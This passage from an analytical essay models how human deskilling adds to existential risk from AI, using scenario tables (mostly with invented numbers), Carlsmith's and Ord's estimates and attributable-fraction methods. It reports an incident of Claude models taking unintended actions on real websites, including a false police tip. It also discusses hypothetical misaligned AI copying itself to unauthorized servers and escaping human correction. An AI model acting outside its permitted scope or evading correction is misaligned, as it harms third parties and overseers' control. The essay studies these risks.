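That next generation may be smaller. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in fall 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026). Graduate enrolment fell by 27% over two years. Press coverage links the fall to AI and to the loss of entry-level jobs. If that is right, this would be an early case of people not acquiring a skill because AI does the work. However, the figures don't show whether AI caused the fall, and they measure how many people study computing rather than how well they learn it. The field had grown quickly until recently, so even a smaller intake might supply enough people to check AI systems.

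An estimator also needs to know how long AI failures go unnoticed, and one incident gives a rough figure. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case in July, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, October 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*).

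The incident is useful evidence about detection delays because it happened at a company with strong reasons to watch its models closely. Detection took at most two months in this case, since that figure includes any time between detection and Anthropic's report. Typical delays could be longer, because the record excludes incidents that nobody has found yet.

The delay in finding the tip is not evidence of deskilling, since it could easily have occurred in the baseline world too. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's staff had once been better at spotting such actions, or that a more practised team would have found this one sooner. The delay may have depended on which records people were reading. The tip was also marked as spam, so it did little harm that could have drawn attention to it.

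### What is missing for a whole society

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better data will be hard to get. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. Records of how people use AI cover far more people, but they show the skills people already have, not whether new ones are forming. Estimators can't yet use either source to measure how much skill a whole society is losing.

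Most of the studies are also very short. The coding experiment took about an hour, and the Polish doctors had used AI for only a few months. The longest exposure was to older automation. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This makes long-term skill loss plausible, but the study covers only one group and doesn't provide a curve that an estimator could extend over thirty years. The article also cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but their worry doesn't measure any loss.

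The experiments on noticing errors test people one at a time, but organisations also have second readers, auditors and outside inspectors, and some failures are visible only at that level. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Even a skilled doctor can't easily discover this by seeing one patient at a time. To estimate the effect across a whole society, we would need to know whether the people who run such checks are losing their skills, and none of the studies here examined them.

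The studies also leave out rare emergencies. The AI was wrong about one in every seven eardrum photographs and 30% of the later mammograms, because researchers need enough errors to count. A serious AI failure might come once in a career, after years when trusting the system was right. People would probably be less watchful then than in an experiment. They might also be under great stress, and the older tables behind SPAR-H suggest that novices suffer more from stress than skilled workers.

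These studies provide the least evidence about relearning. The Norwegian trial tested doctors after the AI was removed, but it found no clear loss for them to recover from. None of the studies measured how long people with a measured loss of skill took to regain it, or compared them with people who had never learned the skill. None tested how well people repair damage that an AI failure has already done. The invented 20% and 30% for unrecovered failures therefore have even less evidence behind them than the figures for uncaught failures.

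## Scenario models and timing

A scenario model divides the future into mutually exclusive cases, estimates the risk in each, and weights each estimate by how likely its case is. Toby Ord's estimate for nuclear war is a very simple example. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century, and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. The case without such a war adds no risk, so the total is 5% times 2%, or 0.1%.

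For deskilling, an estimator needs two risks in every case. If w is the weight of a case, r its risk with deskilling and r₀ its risk without, then

contribution = Σ w × (r − r₀),

as long as deskilling doesn't change the weights. The chain from failure to lasting harm treats all serious AI failures alike. A scenario model allows human skill to matter a lot in some futures and not at all in others.

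### Four cases

All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Weight (invented) | Risk, skills kept (invented) | Risk with deskilling (invented) | Contribution (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable AI | 72% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Ordinary failures | 10% | 2% | 4% | 0.2 points |
| Stoppable misaligned AI | 10% | 10% | 20% | 1.0 points |
| Unstoppable misaligned AI | 8% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 8.8% | 10% | 1.2 points |

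An ordinary failure has no aim behind it, as when an update makes the control software of many power grids misread demand. A stoppable misaligned system might copy itself to unauthorized servers, but it leaves traces that practised people could find in time. An unstoppable one is too fast or too capable for human skill to matter, so its risk is 95% with or without deskilling.

Without deskilling, the weighted risks are 0.2%, 1.0% and 7.6%, which add up to the invented 8.8%. With deskilling, the first two double to 0.4% and 2.0% and the third stays at 7.6%, for a total of 10%. Ordinary failures and stoppable misaligned AI have a combined weight of 20%, the same as the invented chance of a serious failure in the chain.

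In this invented example, deskilling adds 1.2 points of risk, of which 1.0 comes from stoppable misaligned AI. This scenario has the same weight as ordinary failures, and deskilling doubles the risk in both, but the risk without deskilling is five times higher for stoppable misaligned AI. The risks from deskilling and misalignment also overlap in this scenario. Unstoppable misaligned AI accounts for 7.6 of the 10 points of total risk, but deskilling adds nothing to it.

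The weights could come from forecasts or surveys of experts, and some deserve much more care than others. If stoppable misaligned AI had a weight of 5% instead of 10%, and reliable AI took up the difference, the contribution would fall from 1.2 to 0.7 points. The same change to ordinary failures would lower it by only 0.1. (These numbers are invented too.)

"Stoppable" AI has to mean AI that people could stop if they had kept their skills. If it meant AI that people could stop with the skills they actually have, deskilling would move some futures from the stoppable case to the unstoppable one, and an estimator who held the weights of the cases fixed would miss that part of the effect. Some futures will also contain both ordinary failures and misaligned AI, so the estimator needs a rule for assigning them, such as always choosing the more dangerous case.

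The four cases also leave out some risks by setting the risk from reliable AI to zero. Someone could use perfectly reliable AI to build a weapon, and people could gradually lose control of their future while every system worked as intended. Because the reliable-AI case has so much weight, even a small risk in it would matter. If deskilling raised that risk from zero to 0.7%, its contribution to total risk would grow by 0.5 percentage points, though these numbers are again invented.

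Other omissions are harder to correct because nobody has thought of them yet. Ord points out that nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone suggested they could cause a nuclear winter. A cautious estimator might therefore add a scenario for unknown routes to catastrophe, although nobody could be very confident about how human skill would affect it.

### If deskilling changes the weights

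Deskilling could also make the dangerous cases more likely, if deskilled engineers build worse systems or companies that have lost their experts give AI more authority. If w₀ is the weight of a case without deskilling, the contribution becomes

Σ w × (r − r₀) + Σ (w − w₀) × r₀.

The first sum is the effect of deskilling within the cases, and the second is the effect of moving between them.

Suppose deskilling moves one percentage point of weight from reliable AI to stoppable misaligned AI. Total AI risk with deskilling rises from 10% to 10.2%, and the contribution from 1.2 to 1.4 points. If the same point of weight goes to unstoppable misaligned AI instead, the total rises to 10.95% and the contribution to 2.15 points. A shift of one point would then add nearly as much risk as the doubling under stoppable misaligned AI. (All of these numbers are invented.)

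The estimate can depend heavily on an effect that none of the studies of skill loss measured. The baseline so far keeps the weights fixed, so an estimator who lets them change should say so. The weights could also shift the other way, for instance if a company that knew it couldn't check complex systems chose simpler ones.

### A precedent from great-power war

In 2022 the researcher Stephen Clare built a model of this kind for war between great powers. He estimated a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between them before 2100, and a 1% to 2% chance that great-power war leads to an existential catastrophe by then. War might cause a nuclear winter, lead to the use of new weapons, leave a permanent totalitarian regime in charge, or weaken humanity before a second disaster. Clare modeled each of these pathways as a chain of steps with its own probabilities.

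More than 99% of the risk comes from new weapons. Clare thought it more likely than not that someone would invent a powerful new weapon this century. He put the chance of its use at 5% to 30% without a war and 30% to 70% with one. He put the chance that its use would cause an existential catastrophe at 0.1% to 15% without a war and 0.5% to 25% with one.

Clare's two chains for new weapons, one with war and one without, allow the same comparison as the four-case model. Suppose the chance of invention is 60% in both. Without a war, a 15% chance of use and a 6% chance of catastrophe after use give a risk of 0.54%. With a war, the chance of use is 50% and the chance of catastrophe after use is 10%, which gives a risk of 3%. These values are only illustrations picked from within Clare's ranges. If the chance of war is 35%, the average risk is 1.4%. The risk would still be 0.54% if war were impossible,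 so war adds about 0.86 percentage points. Attributing the whole 1.4% to war would include accidents with new weapons that could happen in peacetime.

The other pathways contribute little, often because they need one very unlikely step or several somewhat unlikely ones. For example, Clare gave a 1% chance that a war would end in global totalitarian rule, and a 1% chance that such rule would then be permanent enough to count as existential, for a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. He noted that most of his estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing his main conclusions. That justifies more confidence in the ranking of the pathways than in the total, which depends almost entirely on the new weapons. One of the ranges for those weapons has an upper end fifty times its lower end.

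Clare's total is close to Ord's figure of about 1.7 percentage points for great-power war, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because Ord's figure includes the harm that fear of war does to cooperation. Clare left international tension out of his model because he was too unsure of its effects. It could speed up work on dangerous weapons, but it could also speed up work on defences, or lead countries to adopt different policies so that they don't all make the same mistake.

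Several academics Clare consulted disliked the model. They objected that it lacks feedback, since new weapons can raise or lower tension, and that it leaves out smaller states that might build weapons of their own or draw the great powers into a war. Clare agreed that the model misses some dynamics, probably including feedback. He defended leaving out the smaller states, partly for practical reasons and partly because he thinks most of the risk comes from direct interactions between the great powers.

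The objection about feedback applies to the four cases at least as strongly. People who lose skill hand more work to AI and then lose more skill. In the other direction, a frightening but harmless AI failure could lead a government to pay for training and drills. A model with fixed weights leaves out both processes. An estimator could run it in steps of a few years, using the result of each step to adjust the inputs to the next, but would then have to guess how strongly people react to failures.

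### Risk that arrives before skills fade

In the four-case model, deskilling is already complete when the danger begins. Skills fade over years, so a catastrophe next year would hit a society that still had most of them. If half the exposure to preventable AI failures comes before skills fade, deskilling's contribution roughly halves, from the invented 1.2 points to 0.6.

To be more exact, let h be the preventable risk in each part of the period if people keep their skills, and d the share of the eventual skill loss that has already happened by then. If complete deskilling multiplies this risk by k, then

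contribution = Σ h × d × (k − 1).

Every row of the table uses a k of 2 and a total preventable risk of 1.2%, as in the running example. None of the eventual skill loss affects the first decade, half affects the second and all of it affects the third. All the numbers are invented.

| When the risk arrives | First decade (invented) | Second decade (invented) | Third decade (invented) | Contribution (invented) |
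|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2 points |
| Evenly | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.6 points |
| Mostly late | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.0 points |

Deskilling contributes five times as much when the risk comes late, even though the AI systems are equally dangerous over the whole period and people lose the same skills in both cases. Someone who thinks the early and late patterns are equally likely would use the average, which is again 0.6 points.

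Different skills need different curves because they decline at different speeds. If AI caused the fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy clinics, unaided performance worsened within three months. A company can close a department in weeks. But a student who chose not to study computing in autumn 2026 would probably have graduated around 2030 and taken years more to become an expert, so the fall in US enrolment can hardly affect who checks AI systems in 2028.

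Recovery also happens later than the failure. Suppose an AI system damages a country's power network in the first decade and repairs take fifteen years. The people responsible for catching the failure learned their work before AI did it for them, but many of those who have to finish the repairs did not. Using skill levels from the date of the failure to model both the failure and the recovery would understate what deskilling adds.

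### The pace of AI progress

How much of the exposure comes early depends on how soon AI becomes capable enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that this could be soon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied progress at Anthropic. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR found that capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation by AI is probably most of the reason they are still improving that fast. Outsiders can't fully check this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative.

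In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that some time in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, an AI company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance that the first milestone would come before 2029. The forecasts now put the danger earlier, but forecasts that change this quickly are an unreliable basis for a timing curve.

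The speed of progress after that point affects the weights as well as the timing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because researchers might run short of computing power for experiments. If progress does keep accelerating, unstoppable misaligned AI should get more weight. If a shortage of computing power slows it, people may have longer to deal with systems they can still stop.

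Other evidence suggests that AI is further from replacing people than some forecasts imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time was 33 times the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times the figure from Google's. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

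AI models are also weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. People therefore still have to design such tests themselves, which should slow the loss of that skill. However, OpenAI's agents already succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, so people might soon stop doing those checks, even though a training run is one of the first places where signs of misalignment could appear.

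The forecasting record is a reason to take the early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred, while AI company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Naam's comparison shows that some extrapolations overstate what AI can do at work today, but it doesn't show that progress has stopped.

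An estimator who accepts this evidence should put more of the exposure in the next few years than an even spread would, which makes the estimated contribution from deskilling smaller. The reduction is limited because capable AI may remain dangerous for decades after it arrives, and because faster progress probably also means faster adoption, so people may lose practice sooner.

Oversight can also come under strain without deskilling. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. If so, each of them may have far more work to check, even if they have lost none of their skills. That would raise the risk of missing a failure in the baseline world too.

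Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would require deliberately slowing AI development for many years. This would give researchers more time to make AI safer, but it would also give people more time to lose skills while using existing AI.

As an invented example, suppose a slowdown moved 4 percentage points of probability from scenarios where misaligned AI is unstoppable to scenarios where people could stop it. Total AI risk would fall from 10% to 7%, while deskilling's contribution would rise from 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The slowdown would still be clearly worthwhile, and keeping people in practice during it would become more valuable.

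### Would two disasters have to coincide?

A natural scenario in which deskilling would matter is a long AI outage during some other crisis. Hospitals, power companies and ministries would have to work without AI when they were busiest. Most studies of skill loss measure how well people work without AI, so they fit this scenario better than one in which people must notice a subtle fault.

Ord's argument that two independent 1 in 100 events coincide only 1 time in 10,000 counts against scenarios that need both to happen. He also considered a stronger version, in which the events are more common but only their severe forms make each other worse. Requiring severity lowers the probabilities again, which cancels the advantage of starting with more common events. Wiblin suspected that people overrate such stories because each added detail makes them more vivid but less likely. Ord thought this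 possible, but warned that it is easy to invent a bias to explain why someone else is wrong.

If an AI outage and a crisis are independent, the chance that they coincide is even lower than Ord's figure. As an invented example, suppose that a six-month outage and a six-month crisis each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening over thirty years. If both happen, the chance that they overlap is about 1 in 30, so the combined chance is about 1 in 300,000. At that probability, even an overlap that was certain to cause extinction would add almost nothing to total AI risk.

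Brennan (2019) makes the opposite case in *Combination existential risks*, arguing that many catastrophes humanity could survive separately, such as a nuclear war and a pandemic, may be existential together. There are also many possible pairs. If 20 independent hazards each had a 1 in 100 chance (an invented figure), the chance of at least two happening would be about 1.7%, far above the 1 in 10,000 chance for any particular pair. The number of pairs matters less for the outage scenario, because only 19 of the 190 pairs include the outage, and the two events would still have to overlap.

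Ord acknowledges that the argument fails if the events are correlated, and an outage and a crisis could easily be correlated. In a war, an enemy might attack data centres or the power stations that supply them. The EA Forum's entry *Compound existential risk* includes cases like this, where one event raises the chance of another. If a crisis had a 1 in 100 chance of happening (an invented figure) and 30% of crises caused a long outage, both would happen 0.3% of the time, which is 900 times as often as if they were independent.

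Even then, deskilling may add little. Suppose such a crisis leads to an existential catastrophe 1% of the time if people have kept their skills and 2% of the time if they haven't. The contribution is 0.3% × 1%, or 0.003 percentage points, about one four-hundredth of the 1.2 points in the running example. (These figures are invented as well.)

The result changes if the crisis is common. With Clare's 35% chance of a serious great-power conflict before 2100 and the same invented values for the other steps, the contribution is about 0.1 points. Neither war nor deskilling would be rare on these numbers, and the war would cause the outage, so the coincidence argument is much weaker. It is still uncertain whether a war would disable AI for months, and whether people's skills would matter as much as the example assumes.

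An estimator also has to decide whether AI "brought about" a catastrophe that began with a war and became permanent because AI stopped working. If it did, the outage belongs with the ordinary failures in the four-case model, and the invented 0.1 points would be half of what deskilling contributes there.

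## Double-counting with misalignment risk

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster puts total AI risk at 10%, and an estimator who thinks deskilling contributes 1.2 percentage points adds the two and reports 11.2%. This probably counts deskilling twice, because anyone who forecasts a catastrophe from misaligned AI has to make assumptions about the people who might stop it, including how skilled they will be.

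This double-counting is hard to spot in a single number but easier to see in a forecast built step by step.

### Where human skill enters Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems it can no longer control. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened.

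| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
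| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, so the steps are more useful for their structure than for the 5% figure.

Society's failure to correct the system belongs mainly to step 5. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice an AI system seeking power and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. This would be easy if a lab saw its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut it down, but hard if the system had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. The 60% chance that step 5 doesn't happen depends partly on people managing such cases. Carlsmith also expects future defenders to have better tools, including other AI systems, so the estimate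 doesn't depend on human skill alone.

Skill also matters in earlier steps. Carlsmith doubts step 4 partly because people will probably have seen weaker systems misbehave and may have responded well. In step 3, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, which presumably requires competent testers. Adjusting only step 5 could therefore miss part of the effect of deskilling.

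Suppose the 40% in step 5 already allows for deskilling and would be 35% if people kept their skills. The product would fall from 5.1% to 4.5%, so deskilling would contribute about 0.6 percentage points, all of them inside Carlsmith's figure. If kept skills also lowered step 4 from 65% to 60%, the contribution would be about 1.0 points. (The 35% and the 60% are invented.)

Carlsmith doesn't give human skill its own step, so it is unclear what level of skill he assumed when he put step 5 at 40%. If he assumed people as skilled as those of 2021, his 5.1% total excludes later deskilling. Deskilling that raised step 5 to a hypothetical 45% would then bring the total to 5.8%. Deskilling of that size contributes about 0.6 points whether or not the 40% already includes it, but the estimator should go above Carlsmith's total only if it doesn't. The best way to find out is to ask the forecaster. If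 that isn't possible, an estimator can report both versions.

Some of the risk deskilling adds falls outside an estimate like this. Carlsmith leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned AI seeking power, such as those in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. The estimate would also exclude ordinary AI failures with no aim behind them. In the invented four-case model, ordinary failures accounted for 0.2 of the 1.2 points deskilling added. An estimator can add those 0.2 points to a forecast of misalignment risk, but not the 1.0 points that come from stoppable misaligned AI.

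A much higher forecast of misalignment risk doesn't necessarily leave less room for deskilling to add to it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares gave the steps of a three-step version of the argument probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith gave them 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares has in mind systems that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon, and human skill would seldom help against those. But a change in the last step changes the total more when the earlier steps are nearly certain. If preserving human skills lowered Soares's last step by only one point, to a hypothetical 94%, the total would fall by 0.8 points. Carlsmith's last step would have to fall by about 3.5 points to have the same effect.

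### What Ord's one in ten includes

Toby Ord's estimate for "unaligned AI", about one in ten over the next century, raises a different problem. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird couldn't tell which catastrophes the figure covers. Aird listed five candidates:

- AI that isn't trying to do what its operators want
- AI that is trying, but makes a catastrophic mistake
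- AI that faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator
- AI that gives humanity what it believes it values instead of what it truly values
- AI that does harm as a by-product of its intended use, such as by destabilising nuclear strategy

Ord writes mostly about the first. He also mentions deliberate misuse and "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future", but doesn't make clear whether the one in ten includes them.

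Aird saw three possible readings of the figure. It might cover all five kinds, only some because Ord thinks the others are negligible, or only some because Ord didn't estimate the rest. The second reading seems the least likely, since Ord's table includes a risk of one in a billion.

If the one-in-ten figure covers all five, it already includes all the risk that deskilling adds, so the estimator should add nothing. If it covers only the first, it leaves out the risk that deskilling adds by making catastrophic mistakes more dangerous. The estimator should then add that risk, which is again 0.2 points with the invented numbers.

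Ord's book explains that his estimates already allow for the efforts he expects people to make as the dangers grow. He may have overestimated or underestimated how skilled those people will be.

### Why contributions need not sum to the total

An estimator can double-count when listing the causes of the risk, even without adding anything to a forecast. The table compares four worlds using invented numbers.

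| World | Total AI risk (invented) | Fall from 10% (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 10% | – |
| Without deskilling | 8.8% | 1.2 points |
| Without misalignment | 0.4% | 9.6 points |
| Without either | 0.2% | 9.8 points |

The last two rows follow from the four-case model if every future with misaligned AI had reliable AI instead. The only remaining risk is then from ordinary failures, and it is 0.4% if people lose their skills and 0.2% if they keep them.

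The separate contributions of deskilling and misalignment add up to 10.8 points, which is more than the whole risk. Removing both lowers the risk by only 9.8 points. The 1.0-point difference comes from catastrophes that need both a misaligned system and people too unskilled to stop it. Fixing either problem would prevent these catastrophes, so they count towards both contributions.

The two remedies are therefore partial substitutes. Keeping people's skills up lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points while misalignment remains a danger, but by only 0.2 once it is gone. (These figures are invented too.) Someone optimistic about alignment research should expect less benefit from preserving skills, at least as protection against existential catastrophe. The 0.4% may be too low, however, because people would probably trust AI systems with more work, and lose even more skill, if the systems always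 did what people intended.

### Attributable fractions above 100%

As in multiplier models, the shares of different factors can add up to more than 100%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) says that for diseases they usually do. If someone with high blood pressure and high cholesterol has a heart attack, removing either factor might have prevented it, so researchers may count the same heart attack under both.

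*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* attributes 39.1% of oesophageal cancer deaths to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass index and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These shares add up to 115.8%, which leaves no deaths to attribute to any other cause. Plass and colleagues report a total of 133% for lung cancer and almost 270% for ischaemic heart disease. In the invented example, deskilling's share of total AI risk is 12% and misalignment's is 96%, which add up to 108%.

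A large share for one factor therefore doesn't limit another factor's share. Levine describes reports that attributed about 25% of breast cancer to the major risk factors, which people took to mean that the other 75% was unexplained. Similarly, someone who heard that misalignment accounts for 96% of AI risk (a made-up figure) might conclude that deskilling can't account for more than 4%.

A factor's share of a risk also grows when researchers define the factor more broadly. In Levine's extreme example, someone could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over 15 years old. Similarly, if "misalignment" covers every economy or state that has stopped serving people, as Kulveit and colleagues use the word, its share of AI risk will approach 100% even though no one has learned more about the causes.

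One common correction, which Plass and colleagues describe, multiplies fractions instead of adding them. Removing deskilling leaves 88% of the invented risk and removing misalignment leaves 4%, so removing both should leave 0.88 × 0.04, or about 3.5%, of the invented risk. That would be a remaining risk of 0.35%, but the figure in the table is 0.2%. The correction keeps the total below 100%, but it assumes that removing deskilling always cuts the risk by the same proportion. In the example, removing deskilling cuts the risk by 12% when misalignment is present and by half when it is absent.

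Sometimes the excess comes from the arithmetic alone. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. A standard formula gives 16.7% and 37.5% as the shares of cases due to each exposure, or 54% in total, but removing both exposures would prevent only 44% of cases. The total is too high because the formula, applied to one exposure at a time, treats everyone without that exposure as having the lowest risk, including people who have the other one. Removing each exposure separately would lower the actual risk by 11% and 33%, which add up to 44%. Calculating every contribution from the same set of worlds, as in the table above, avoids this error.

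### Two ways to report the overlap

The simplest way to avoid misleading readers is to report each contribution separately and state the overlap. With the invented numbers, deskilling contributes 1.2 points and misalignment contributes 9.6, with 1.0 point counted in both. Readers can then calculate that removing both would reduce total risk by 1.2 + 9.6 − 1.0 = 9.8 points.

This becomes unwieldy as the list of factors grows, because even five factors have 26 possible combinations of two or more. The oesophageal cancer study does something similar for its five factors, assigning 41.9% of deaths to single factors, about 33% to combinations and 25.4% to other causes.

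The alternative is a Shapley division, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. It averages what each factor's removal saves over every possible order of removal. With two factors there are only two orders. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Order of removal | Saved by removing deskilling (invented) | Saved by removing misalignment (invented) | Total (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling first | 1.2 points | 8.6 points | 9.8 points |
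| Misalignment first | 0.2 points | 9.6 points | 9.8 points |
| Average | 0.7 points | 9.1 points | 9.8 points |

Each factor gets half of the overlap, and the results add up. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, describe the same calculation for diseases, where it goes by the name of average attributable fraction. If R is the total risk and R(S) is the risk after removing a set of factors S, the share of factor j when it is the next to go is

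(R(S) − R(S and j)) / R.

Deskilling's share is 12% if it goes first and 2% if it goes second, which averages to 7%. These shares are also invented. The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of risk factors. Ferguson and colleagues analysed ten risk factors for stroke, which can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders. They therefore recommend averaging over a random sample of at least 1,000 orders.

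They also warn that one factor may change another. A better diet lowers blood pressure, so removing a bad diet first leaves less to gain from treating blood pressure. Similarly, if deskilling leads to more misaligned systems, its contribution should include the misalignment that removing deskilling would prevent. Ferguson and colleagues found that ignoring such links can badly distort the share calculated for a particular order of removal, while the average across orders may be less distorted because some errors cancel out.

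A government can use the separate contribution to estimate how much total AI risk would fall if deskilling disappeared and nothing else changed. If it expects others to solve misalignment first, it should use the 0.2 points instead. The Shapley figure is for dividing a single total among its causes, for example in a pie chart. It is a poor guide to what a training programme could achieve, because removing deskilling would not lower risk by 0.7 points either before or after misalignment is solved.

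The Shapley figure also depends on which factors the estimator includes. Suppose every misaligned system in the invented example escaped only because developers were racing one another, and the estimator adds the race as a third factor. Three factors now share the 1.0-point overlap, so deskilling's figure falls from 0.7 to about 0.5 points. The risk itself is unchanged, and removing deskilling alone would still reduce it by 1.2 points.

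Levine goes further and cites the statistician Kempthorne, who argued that dividing causation among factors that act together is meaningless. That seems right if the division is meant to describe how catastrophes happen. But the division is harmless as a bookkeeping convention, provided the separate contributions appear next to it.

### The overlap with gradual disempowerment

A second overlap is with gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without a sudden catastrophe. The two kinds of risk can be hard to separate in an estimate. For example, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that he put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%.

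Wiblin asked Duvenaud to split the risk between acute and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave one figure for both, 70% to 80%. He used "doom" to mean a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are still alive. He thinks the most likely future is one in which humanity goes some way towards gradual disempowerment and then fails at alignment or loses control in a much faster takeover. His figure therefore includes much of the risk Carlsmith estimated, over a longer period, so an estimator can't use it as the risk from gradual disempowerment alone.

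The 70% to 80% figure also depends heavily on a value judgement. Duvenaud expects competition to replace people with beings that are better at growing and care about little else. If he thought a future full of such beings was good, he would put the probability of doom at only 5% to 10%, and the remaining risk would come mainly from a lasting world power that might impose the wrong values.

People can lose influence without losing any skill. Duvenaud compares humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also expects politicians to do little more than pass on what their AI advisers tell them, which may serve voters better at first. Deskilling probably does matter in this case, because a politician who has passed on advice for years may no longer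 be able to tell when it is bad.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that gradual disempowerment adds 2 percentage points to the invented 10%, but would add only 1.5 if people kept their skills. Total AI risk is then 12%. Misalignment contributes 9.6 points, gradual disempowerment 2 and deskilling 1.7. These add up to 13.3 points, but removing all three would lower total risk by only 11.8, because 1.5 of deskilling's 1.7 points are also counted under misalignment or gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud's most likely future would create another overlap, since both gradual disempowerment and misalignment play a part in it.

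An estimator can avoid double-counting by recording each imagined catastrophe once, along with every condition whose removal would have prevented it. The estimator then doesn't need to decide which condition was the "real" cause.

### Do risks and risk factors differ?

Some people doubt that the distinction between a risk and a risk factor means much. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* gives the example of a pandemic that decimates humanity, followed by a war that ends civilisation for good. People usually call the pandemic a risk and the war a risk factor, even though the war causes the final collapse in this example.

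The writer also argues that probability theory treats the two alike, because of the symmetry described earlier. In the invented example with heavy and light AI use, the average risk is 14.8% in futures with deskilling, compared with 10% across all futures. Learning that a catastrophe had happened would raise the probability of deskilling from 50% to 74%. Both probabilities rise by a factor of 1.48.

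A reply in the same discussion follows Judea Pearl in basing causation on the distinction between what someone manipulates and what changes as a result. In the invented example, the symmetry disappears when someone intervenes. Preventing deskilling in every future would lower the risk from 10% to 8.8%, and imposing it in every future would raise the risk to 11.2%. But preventing the catastrophe at the last moment, say by a lucky shutdown, would leave the probability of deskilling at 50%, because any loss of skills would already have happened.

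Epidemiologists have long defined causes in this way. *Educational note: types of causes* quotes Abraham Lilienfeld's 1957 definition, under which a factor may be a cause of a disease if reducing exposure to the factor also reduces the disease. Similarly, the contribution of deskilling is how much existential risk would fall if deskilling were reduced, so the reply is right about what matters for estimating it.

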